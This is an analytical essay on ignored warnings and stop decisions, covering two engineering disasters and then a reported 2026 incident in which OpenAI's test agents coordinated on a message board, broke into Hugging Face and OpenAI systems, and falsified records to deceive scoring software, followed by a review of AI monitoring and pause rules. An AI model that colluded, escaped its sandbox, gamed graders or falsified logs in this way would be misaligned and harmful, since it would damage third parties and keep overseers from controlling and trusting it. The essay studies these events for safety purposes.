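Several parties could have stopped the excavation. The builder controlled the site and had designed the temporary bracing. The LTA owned the project, and its most senior officer on the contract had overall control. The committee blamed the builder for the collapse, but held that officer primarily accountable for the LTA's failure to stop the work. The government's Chief Inspector of Factories could also issue a stop-work order, and did so immediately after the collapse. Four days later, according to the National Library Board, the LTA halted excavation at other sites on the line.

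The roles overlapped badly. The person legally responsible for supervising the works was also the LTA's project director, and the LTA housed the building control unit for its own projects. ENR's *Plenty of Blame to Go Around as Singapore Probes Collapse* (2004) reports from the hearings that when the LTA questioned the temporary works, the builder's engineer replied that the LTA could not dictate their design. Magnus and colleagues concluded that the complicated relationships left a "critical decision-making gap" and caused uncertainty on the site.

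All of the people closest to the decision were also under pressure to finish the railway. Endicott writes that the site was trying to complete two months of work in one, to hand the tunnel over to the track-laying contractor. The deadline more likely made each explanation for the readings slightly easier to accept than led a particular manager to weigh it against the alarms and choose the deadline. Nobody has shown that a manager made such a choice. The gradual influence would be harder to prove and is probably more common.

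### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a tailings dam at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, in Minas Gerais, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies, which had stopped adding tailings to the dam in 2016. The slope gave way in less than ten seconds, and 9.7 million cubic metres of material flowed out within five minutes, according to *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019).

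The dam had inclinometers, survey points, a radar and, according to IHU (2019), a Brazilian university institute, 94 piezometers and 41 water-level gauges. Robertson and colleagues found that none of these instruments had detected a significant change, and a drone film made a week before the collapse showed no sign of distress. Satellite data that experts analysed afterwards showed less than 36 mm of movement in a year, which looked like ordinary settling. The tailings were brittle because iron oxide had bonded the grains together, so they could lose their strength after very little movement. Buka Environmental (2020) also notes that, because of this brittleness, there was no observable deformation before the failure. An alarm based on displacement or velocity would not have gone off in time at any threshold that a mine could have tolerated.

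The most important warning was the dam's *factor of safety*, the strength available divided by the strength needed to stay standing. In 2018 the German certification company TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for the kind of sudden failure that later occurred. A panel of outside experts had advised Vale to require at least 1.3. TÜV SÜD still signed the declaration of stability that the regulator required. A forensic report quoted by the newspaper Brasil de Fato concludes that both companies knew the dam was only marginally stable.

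Vale had also tried to lower the water level inside the dam. It installed 14 horizontal drains in 2018 but stopped after an incident while drilling the fifteenth. The water level remained high near the foot of the dam.

TÜV SÜD was in a weak position to refuse its signature, since Vale had hired it both as a consultant and as the external auditor. One of its engineers told the police that a Vale manager had asked whether TÜV SÜD was going to sign, and that he had taken this as a threat to its contract. He was a suspect at the time and had reason to spread the blame. There was a conflict of interest regardless of his account, because auditors delivered their reports to the mine owner that paid them, and the owner passed the reports on to the regulator. Prosecutors later charged 11 current or former Vale employees and five people from TÜV SÜD with homicide, according to CIM Magazine's *An unhappy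 anniversary*.

In January 2019 some recently automated piezometers gave abnormal readings, and staff at Vale and TÜV SÜD exchanged emails about them in the last two days before the dam collapsed. Vale later attributed the readings to an error in setting up the system. That may be correct, and it is consistent with the expert panel's findings. If so, the staff were right to doubt the instruments, but the dam still had a margin of only 9%. Vale could have moved people out of the mine's canteen and offices, which stood directly below the dam, while someone checked the readings.

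The regulator, Agência Nacional de Mineração (ANM), heard little of this. IHU reports that Vale sent ANM an inspection report on 21 December but recorded the inspections of 8 and 22 January only in its own system. Vale said none of its inspections had found deterioration, and it is unclear whether the company had missed a deadline. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel* (2020), ANM accused Vale in a technical report of withholding information that could have prevented the disaster.

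No siren warned the workers when the dam gave way at 12:28 p.m., while many of them were at lunch. Vale's chief executive said that the mud had engulfed the siren before it could sound. The inquiry by Brazil's lower house, the Câmara dos Deputados, found deficiencies in the emergency plan. A better siren would have helped people farther down the valley, but probably few of those in the canteen. Mud moving at 20 metres per second covers a kilometre in 50 seconds. People just below the dam would have had too little time to escape after an alarm, so the only reliable way to protect them was to keep them out of the area before the collapse.

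Experts still disagree about what set off the collapse. Robertson and colleagues, whose panel Vale had created, attribute it to slow internal movement combined with heavy rain. They used simulations to rule out the drilling being done on the dam that day to install a piezometer. According to the forensic report in Brasil de Fato, water used in the drilling could have raised the pressure enough to cause the collapse. Sayão and Terzariol (2021), in *Relatório Revisão Barragem 1*, a review for Brazilian prosecutors, also consider the drilling a possible cause. Nobody could have known the trigger beforehand, but Vale had been told that the dam was close to failure, which meant that even a small trigger could make it collapse.

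### Alarms that leave no inquiry behind

Nicoll Highway and Brumadinho are well documented because people died. When an engineer dismisses an alarm and nothing happens, nobody holds an inquiry. Inquiries therefore cover only the dismissals that went wrong, and their readers may conclude that engineers dismiss alarms recklessly.

Suppose 100 sites each dismiss 50 alarms a year, and five of the 50,000 dismissals over ten years are wrong and lead to disasters. Inquiries examine only those five, so their reports describe none of the correct dismissals, which make up all but one in 10,000 of the total.

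The dismissals may still have been unreasonable, depending on the cost of a check. If one alarm in 10,000 precedes a disaster that costs $100 million, dismissing an alarm without a check costs $10,000 on average. If a check costs $2,000 and would have prevented the disaster, the sites should have checked every time, even though 9,999 checks out of 10,000 would have found nothing. If a check costs $50,000, dismissing the alarm was cheaper. Judging the practice requires the total number of alarms and the cost of checking them, and inquiries supply neither.

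Studying only disasters also leaves out wrong decisions that happened to cause no harm. The Stavå bridge stayed open on a crushed support and no one was hurt. People know of the case mainly because two people involved wrote about it. The record of disasters therefore exaggerates how often dismissing an alarm is wrong, and it also omits many wrong dismissals.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the evidence. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who had been told how a historical conflict ended judged that ending more likely than people who had not been told. Hindsight can also make it hard to understand why anyone stayed despite the warnings listed by the Singapore committee, which include groaning steel and falling brackets. Deep excavations often have cracks, leaks and settling ground, and the committee does not give figures for how many with the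 same signs stayed up. The objections that experts raised in January 2004 are better evidence because they were made before the collapse and identified the actual error.

Reuters found that an internal Vale document from October 2018 had put the Brumadinho dam's chance of failure at 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the company's own limit. The collapse alone cannot prove that estimate wrong, since events that unlikely do sometimes happen. The dam's thin safety margin and brittle tailings make the estimate look much too low, but a better test would be how many dams with similar estimates have failed.

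Regulators could collect the data for such tests. Brazil's mining regulator counted 905 registered mining dams in January 2022 and publishes each dam's emergency level as it changes (ANM, 2022). Researchers could count how many dams at each level later failed, recovered after repairs, or proved to have been sound. Operators could also record every alarm they dismiss, why they dismissed it, and what happened next. The Telfer gold mine similarly used its own collapses to test its thresholds.

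### Remedies on the site

After the Nicoll Highway collapse, Singapore's Ministry of Manpower inspected the LTA's other deep excavations. It found evacuation plans and regular drills, but no clear guidelines on when to evacuate immediately. A trigger action response plan provides such guidelines. It helps most when a responder is inclined to explain an alarm away, because it requires action before anyone has settled on an explanation. The evacuation below Bingham Canyon's Jordan Slide followed such a plan and is some evidence that this approach works.

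However, the Nicoll site already had alert, action and alarm levels, and they failed because engineers who wanted to continue could raise them. An action fixed in advance protects people only if the threshold is equally hard to change, so someone outside the project team should have to approve any increase, and the old threshold should apply until they do. Lowering a threshold should need no approval. Nicoll Highway is direct evidence for this remedy, because people outside the builder's team had found the error in the model about three months before the collapse but had no veto. A single case can't show how often a reviewer would catch such errors. Reviews also take time, so a site that is still learning how its ground behaves would need a reviewer who can answer within a day.

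Singapore made several changes along these lines. According to Endicott, independent engineers now check temporary works, and the LTA hires the monitoring specialists directly instead of through the builder. The LTA also requires site staff to report readings above a trigger value at once to a committee that includes senior staff. Deep excavations there now also need qualified geotechnical engineers, according to STRUCTURE magazine (2021). It is hard to tell how much these changes have helped. Singapore also had a good safety record before 2004, so years without a collapse are weak evidence for the new rules. A very similar excavation collapsed in September 2007, but it was in another city, where Singapore's rules did not apply.

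Giving everyone on the site the right to stop work helps people who see the danger but lack authority. The Singapore committee wanted stop-work orders to be a realistic option and recommended that workers be free to report unsafe practices and remove hazards themselves. A 1981 international labour convention already protects workers who leave a situation they reasonably believe to be an imminent and serious danger. The right is most valuable when people can see or hear the danger, as they could on the morning of 20 April. It would not have helped at Brumadinho, where the workers on the dam noticed nothing wrong. Its value also depends on how employers treat those who use it. If a company sends a labourer home without pay after a false alarm, that labourer and anyone who saw it happen will probably not stop work in future.

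Naming deputies, as the Turtle Mountain plan did, is a simple way to reduce the chance that nobody answers. If each responder has a 10% chance of missing a call, the chance that everyone misses it is 1% with one deputy and 0.1% with two, provided that no shared cause, such as a network failure or public holiday, affects them all. The calls should go to one named person at a time, because if ten people receive the same message, each may assume that another is dealing with it.

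A time limit needs a stronger consequence than a second message, because a busy manager can ignore that too. Under a default pause, work stops when the time runs out, and a manager who wants to continue has to show that the alarm is false. This shifts the burden of proof in the direction the Singapore committee wanted, but there is no good measurement of how it affects accidents or costs. A default pause would be a poor rule where stopping is itself dangerous. Halting an excavation with a level of struts missing can leave the walls unsupported, and the committee's experts listed long unsupported spans among the factors that worsened the Nicoll Highway collapse.

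### Review boards and regulators

None of these measures is enough if everyone with authority on the site works for the organisation that would pay for stopping. Sending each alarm to an outside party makes it harder to suppress, but Brazil's experience shows that this can achieve little. After another tailings dam collapsed at Mariana in 2015, the government required mines to report on their dams every two weeks. Vale did so, according to a second article from IHU (2019), but the reports contained what the company chose to enter and did not prevent the Brumadinho disaster. Readings sent straight from the instruments to the regulator would be harder to filter, though at Brumadinho even those might have looked normal. An outsider there most needed to see and question the stability calculation.

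A mining industry association, the United Nations Environment Programme and a network of investors published the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management in 2020 in response to Brumadinho. For dams whose failure would have very high or extreme consequences, the operator must appoint an independent review board of senior specialists, who certify in writing that they follow good practice in avoiding conflicts of interest. The board reports to an executive who answers to the company's chief executive. The standard also requires operators to deal with abnormal readings through trigger action response plans, to base part of the pay of those responsible on safety, and not to retaliate against whistleblowers.

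A review board can catch errors that a project team has persuaded itself to accept, and Nicoll Highway suggests that teams make such errors and that outsiders can find them. But the operator selects and pays the board's members, and they can only advise. Vale already had outside experts, who recommended a factor of safety of 1.3. If the company had followed that recommendation, it could not have made the 2018 declaration. No study has compared failures at dams with and without these boards, and tailings dams fail so rarely that a comparison would take many years. Sending the regulator a copy of the board's advice would take little effort and would make the advice harder for the company to ignore.

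A regulator can go further and order the operator to act. ANM sets emergency levels from 1 to 3, and it has used them on uncertain evidence. Itabira Online reports that ANM announced a rise from level 1 to level 2 for B1-A, another dam in the Brumadinho area. Studies had found marginal stability, but too little was known about the ground for the results to be conclusive. The municipality then began informing residents just below the dam about an evacuation. In 2018, by contrast, a signed declaration outweighed a similar result. B1-A may have been able to stand for decades, in which case the residents will have gone through an evacuation unnecessarily.

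Rules can also make some decisions unnecessary. ANM's *Nota Técnica n. 05/2019* (2019) gave the technical reasons for new rules on dams that, like the one at Brumadinho, had been raised in stages on top of their own tailings. The 2019 rules banned this method and also banned canteens and offices from the area that the mud would reach first if a dam failed. Keeping people out of that area protects them better than any alarm, because it works even if the instruments detect nothing.

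Legal power is of little use to a regulator that can't check what operators tell it. IHU reports that in 2017 Brazil's mining regulator inspected tailings dams 305 times nationwide and visited 74 dams in Minas Gerais, the state with the most mining. Only 36% of its enforcement actions that year included a site visit. Regulators can also have conflicts of interest, as the LTA's building control unit did. After the collapse, Singapore closed the unit and gave its work to a separate authority.

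## Alarms and decisions in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the break-in had ended. Its staff had seen warning signs since late May, and its software had raised two alarms before the break-in began.

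The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes without direct internet access. It switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released.

Most of the known dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. On the same day, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It describes what the agents did but does not examine the decisions of OpenAI's staff, so OpenAI itself is the main source on those decisions. OpenAI's report includes several facts that embarrass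 the company, and these are easier to believe than its statements about how well its new safeguards work.

### The sequence of signals and decisions

Times are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | Signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees unauthorised messaging by an agent and unauthorised internet access | None that OpenAI has reported |
| 27 June | Alarm: agents are scanning the internal network | On-call staff trace it to a test run and advise that stopping is not required |
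| 5 July | Alarm after a shared software repository fails | Staff take the repository offline and repair it |
| 7 July | None | Testing resumes |
| 11–13 July | No alarm at OpenAI during the intrusion | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Alarm: unusual activity involving internal accounts | Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
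| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks the test |
| 23–29 July | Staff find a remaining version of the research model | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives in stages |

The first two alarms came 14 days and six days before the intrusion. The alarm that led OpenAI to stop the tests came just over eight days after the intrusion began, and staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. Counting from the observation in late May, OpenAI had more than six weeks to prevent the break-in.

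### An alarm with a known cause

The responders on 27 June traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run. They also found that its agents were leaving messages for one another in the shared repository and using it to reach other parts of the network. The responders had confirmed that the alarm was real and found its source, but they did not recognise its significance, which was that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were cooperating.

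OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons for letting the run continue. Scanning a network may have looked normal in a test of hacking skill. But as at the Stavå bridge, knowing the cause did not make the alarm false, and the responders still had to find out whether anyone had authorised the scanning.

Pausing a test run is also much cheaper than closing a bridge. Suppose a day's pause would have cost $100,000 in idle computers and delay, and an attack on another company would have cost $50 million. By the break-even rule, pausing would have been worthwhile if the chance of such an attack that day was above 0.2%. OpenAI later found that the agents had gained administrator rights over the repository on 26 June, the day before the alarm. The agents kept those rights until 5 July.

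It is harder to judge how unreasonable the advice was, because OpenAI's report does not give the number of similar alarms that staff had investigated and rightly let pass. Other inquiries that begin with a disaster have the same weakness. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is harsher and describes the company as missing several warnings and failing to act on them. The responders already knew about the messages, so the case against the advice doesn't rest only on hindsight.

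### Repair and restart

Late on 4 July, the agents used the repository so heavily that it failed. After the alarm on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control. The responders took the repository offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they had found and had a rebuilt version running early the next day. They also reported the main flaw to the software's developer. As a response to vulnerable software, this was quick and orderly.

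According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the agents' message board or understand what the messaging meant. One team had seen the board in May, and the on-call responders had found it eight days earlier. Neither discovery had reached the people who decided what to repair, so they fixed the software but did nothing about the behaviour that had damaged it.

The rebuild erased the agents' messages but left the research model unchanged. OpenAI had trained this model while agents could leave each other messages, and later found that training had reinforced this kind of improvised cooperation. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, hours after testing resumed, and had a new message board by that afternoon.

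Wijk and colleagues report that researchers launched at least tens of thousands of agents after the restart, many of which ran for several days. OpenAI could have restarted in stages, the way a damaged bridge is reopened. It could have begun with a few hundred agents while someone read their transcripts. Since the messaging resumed so soon, a trial of a day or two might have revealed it, although fewer agents would have been less likely to find one another.

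### Eight days without an alarm

The intrusion began early on 11 July, when a Hugging Face server first returned internal data to an agent. OpenAI's software raised no alarm. The company had AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but used them mainly on agents that wrote code for its staff, and much less on research and testing. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI explained that it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". It is hard to see why a hacking test with an unreleased model and reduced safeguards was not monitored as closely.

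Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that keeping close watch on agents' logs is basic practice. He is not a neutral judge, because his company was attacked, but OpenAI has since extended its monitoring along these lines. Staff received no alarm because nobody had set one for the relevant readings, as with the slack struts at Nicoll Highway.

Nobody at OpenAI made a decision that ended the intrusion. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same time, and by early that day the eleven agents that a later analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators had all stopped. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

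### The alarm that stopped the tests

On 19 July, a security tool raised an alarm after detecting unusual use of internal accounts. This was a separate event, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. Between the alarm and the first stop, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the security tool's sensors, which an intruder might be able to use to interfere with the next alarm.

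A delay of five and a half hours was too long to prevent that. The same delay on 11 July would still have left time to prevent much of the damage at Hugging Face. If an alarm had gone off at 04:38, when the server first returned internal data, staff would have begun stopping the tests at 10:12. An agent first executed its own commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07, nearly six hours later. Agents would already have obtained some credentials, so stopping the tests would not have prevented all of the damage. OpenAI lost eight days because no alarm went off, far more than it lost by responding slowly.

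On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. It had also found one of OpenAI's server names in its investigation, so it might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI without this alarm. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July.

Shutting down the models took longer than blocking the test. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself and of models derived from it. An operator must know where every copy of a model is running to pause it completely, and staff had missed one version, which they shut down on 29 July.

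### Who could decide

In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo written before OpenAI's technical report, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien asked whether OpenAI had rules for telling its leaders about such incidents, and whether staff had followed them. The report addresses these questions only indirectly. In it, OpenAI plans, among other changes, to clarify who decides to pause an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Staff had faced several of these decisions between May and July, so it was probably unclear at the time who had the authority to intervene. On 27 June, the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, but the report does not identify who received this advice or who could have overruled it.

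Pressure to finish the tests may have contributed. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces part of a New York Times report from 29 September. According to the report, two employees emailed executives months before the incident because they worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

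The newspaper's reporters saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than the employees' recollections alone. It shows that executives had heard about the weakness in monitoring and had put the schedule first, but not that the on-call staff in June, or whoever approved the restart in July, were thinking about release dates.

### Would the newer monitoring have worked?

OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have detected the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because agents had been back on the internet for three days by then and often described their plans in their reasoning.

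This claim is retrospective, however, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident and studied the agents' transcripts with hindsight. Like the thresholds at Telfer, the new monitors will probably do worse on cases their developers have not already seen. OpenAI's report also gives no false alarm rate for them.

A page would have helped only if someone had acted on it. In June, an alarm went off at OpenAI two weeks before the intrusion, but the run continued. The company now expects responders to pause an activity unless they can quickly show that the alarm is false. However, the retrospective claim covers only the page, not how people would have responded to it.

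### What the agents did

Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

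The agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained the answers. Most joined the attack at least partly to learn how this software worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include such a check.

The agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task. At least one refused to take part for this reason, but such objections rarely changed what the agents did. Hundreds of agents had the relevant information, but a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. OpenAI therefore could not rely on the agents to raise the alarm. An operator could give agents a reporting channel, but this incident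 does not show whether they would use it.

Agents also falsified some records of their own actions. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the record of a command or its result did not match what the computer had done. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The agents' reasoning was almost always about deceiving the scoring software, and rarely about deceiving people. The investigators found no agent that had managed to change earlier entries in its transcript, but they could not rule out subtler falsification.

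The transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators contain false entries, which is a problem for any AI monitor that relies on the same transcripts. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring software and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries unless its monitors use a different record, and neither report explains the discrepancy. The search found no attempts by agents to falsify their written reasoning, which is somewhat reassuring. The steps the agents took to prepare a false record were also visible in the transcripts, so a monitor that read everything had a chance of catching them.

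### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI asked for the outside investigation and chose the period it would cover, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first messages in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the models and their behaviour. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

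The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices but could not run the research model, which the company had locked away. There was far too much text for them to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although agents using that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

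The investigators' findings changed as OpenAI gave them more access. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, and the transcripts it supplied at that point turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. It invited the investigators back twice and eventually gave them a nearly complete set. They did not discover until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified records.

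In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) find the limits of the investigation more frightening than the new details about the agents. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that OpenAI's own report leaves out all of its employees' reasoning. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) points out that it also omits the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents.

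Some of the limits are defensible, because OpenAI was still investigating and had good reason to restrict access to a model that had just attacked another company. The criticism is strongest on human decisions, since no outsider examined why the observation in May was not escalated, why the run continued in June or who approved the restart in July.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Unlike the auditors at Brumadinho, they took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their choices in drafting and negotiating the report.

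Covino and colleagues think the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state laws, which leaves the public dependent on what OpenAI chooses to disclose. State investigators may learn more. Axios reported that in August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents.

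## Deciding what an AI monitor may stop and when to page people

On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the agents that had set off an alarm. OpenAI has since given its responders a deadline, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published their own rules. The rules differ mainly in whether a person looks at the alarm before or after software stops the agent.

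### OpenAI's default pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the new procedure. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every fragment of text it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI monitors, which examine the agent's commands, written reasoning and full sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

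This is a default pause, but people have to carry it out. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that it was still building software that ends a test when nobody answers a page. Without that software, an agent keeps running if the responder sleeps through the call, which is when a default is most useful. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes fully autonomous shutdown as the end goal for severe problems.

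The new rule's effect also depends on what counts as a false alarm. The responders on 27 June had correctly traced the network scanning to a test run. If an alarm is false only when no agent has done anything unauthorised, the rule would have required them to pause the run. If knowing the cause is enough to call an alarm false, the run would still have continued. The word "conclusively" suggests the stricter reading. However, OpenAI describes the deadline as part of its monitoring of agents' reasoning, whereas conventional security tools raised the alarms on 27 June and 19 July. The same deadline should apply to both.

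Under a stricter rule, the monitor would pause the activity at once and people would use the half hour to decide whether to resume it, much as the Zermatt road closes before anyone checks the webcams. Using the earlier invented figures of $100,000 for a day's pause and $50 million for an attack on another company, a half-hour pause costs about $2,100, which is worthwhile if the chance of an attack starting in that time is above 1 in 24,000. Interrupting a large training run may cost far more. If half an hour cost $100,000, the chance would have to exceed 1 in 500. Even that is a low threshold for an alarm that means an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary.

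### Stopping the agent before anyone looks

In released versions of Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities, OpenAI lets software automatically stop potentially unauthorised activity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), people using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may then have to review the action before the task continues. When another company's software uses the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops.

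OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes the limits of automatic stopping. The monitor reviews actions while the agent keeps working, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. Some types of request can trigger an alert but not an automatic stop, and the system doesn't cover one older type at all. An alert marked as paused confirms only that OpenAI has registered a block, so the developer still has to check whether the task has stopped.

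In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It then built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious ones, for its test environments. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), if a model aggressively probes the environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The agent has already stopped when that person investigates, so a slow response does much less harm.

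Before these incidents, Anthropic mostly reviewed a sample of test records after the tests had run. It also had a system that checked, after a delay, the agents its own staff used. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) says that researchers read about 50 records of agents' work a week and reported strange behaviour on the company's internal Slack. A weekly review can reveal a pattern and lead to a fix, but it is too slow to stop an agent in the middle of a task.

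In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) describe Google DeepMind's plan to review low-risk, reversible actions after a delay and block particularly dangerous ones, such as major cyberattacks, before they run. A prototype monitor has reviewed a million coding tasks and passes its findings to people. Google used what it learned to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent, so the company can respond to problems such as accidental data deletion as they emerge.

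Shah and Flynn name three measures of a monitoring system: the share of activity it covers, the share of misbehaviour it catches, and the time to response. Unlike OpenAI, they don't set a deadline for responders. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the ability to shut down an agent in real time as something companies might need to build later.

### What a half-hour deadline would have prevented

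On 11 July, an agent first obtained a Hugging Face server's credentials at 04:38, and they were on the agents' message board at 05:04. That took 26 minutes, which is less than the 30 minutes OpenAI aims to send an alert within. The 30 minutes also start only when the monitoring system surfaces the activity, which may be some time after it happens. Even if the system had noticed immediately, a team that took 30 minutes to send the alert and another 30 to check it and pause the agents would have paused them at 05:38, 34 minutes after the credentials were on the board.

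A pause at 05:38 would still have come ten and a half hours before an agent first executed its own commands on a Hugging Face server. So a rule that acts too late to stop one harm can be fast enough to stop a worse one in the same incident. On 19 July, the alarm went off at 12:03, and a pause half an hour later would have come more than two hours before agents read the 956 stored secrets.

If OpenAI is right that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in, the 26 minutes would not have mattered in this case. But operators can't assume that an agent will spend a day preparing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The agent was working on a routine task with an access key that allowed more than its owner realised. Nobody could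 have responded to a page in time, so only blocking the command before it ran, or giving the key narrower rights, would have helped.

### How well people check agents' actions

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. This protection can weaken when requests are frequent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

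A 2026 experiment by Anthropic is better evidence. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and that partway through each session Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. According to Hyrax, a software company's website, the testers did not know what the experiment was measuring, and only 143 (13.6%) caught the command. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

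If the classifier and the human check made independent mistakes, the classifier would miss 11% of dangerous commands and people would miss 86.4% of those, leaving about 9.5%. Adding the human check would therefore catch only one or two more dangerous commands in every hundred, and users would have to answer every request.

Anthropic sells the agent that uses this classifier, so it has an interest in the result. The testers may also have cared less about damage than people working on their own files would. The catch rate also doesn't count harmless commands blocked by mistake, so a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%. These objections seem unlikely to reverse such a large gap for obvious dangers. They leave more doubt about subtle ones, where a person may know that a harmless-looking command would ruin a particular project.

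People may do better with fewer and larger decisions. Hyrax also reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. Hyrax infers that they read the plans carefully and click through the individual requests. This suggests that a person's attention is better spent on the plan than on a long series of commands. The 39% figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger, though, because some rejections must reflect a preference for a different approach.

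Specialists with more time also dismiss real alarms. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for faults in the tasks it trains its models on, such as a task that a model can pass by cheating. Human reviewers had no half-hour deadline, but they wrongly dismissed some of the monitors' flags as false alarms, and the faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. Anthropic doesn't report how often reviewers made this mistake, and because the alarms concerned training tasks, they provide little direct evidence about responders who have to judge an agent's actions.

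Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI's default pause needs a similar safeguard, because a tired responder can declare an alarm false as easily as a user can click "approve". The responder should have to record the evidence for dismissing an alarm, and a colleague should later recheck a sample of the dismissed alarms.

### When a stop comes too late or fails

Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from two public databases in which interactions between people and AI systems had gone wrong. In 60 of them, someone could see the problem but had no useful chance to stop the action before it took effect. In 42, someone tried to stop the system or hand the task to a person, but this did not restore human control. An incident can belong to both groups.

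Of the 60 incidents in which there was no time to intervene, 54 involved highly autonomous systems, which did much of their work without a person taking part, though such systems were involved in only 242 of the 695 incidents overall. They were also involved in 17 of the 42 failed interventions. Some of the other failed interventions involved chatbots that continued unwanted behaviour after users objected.

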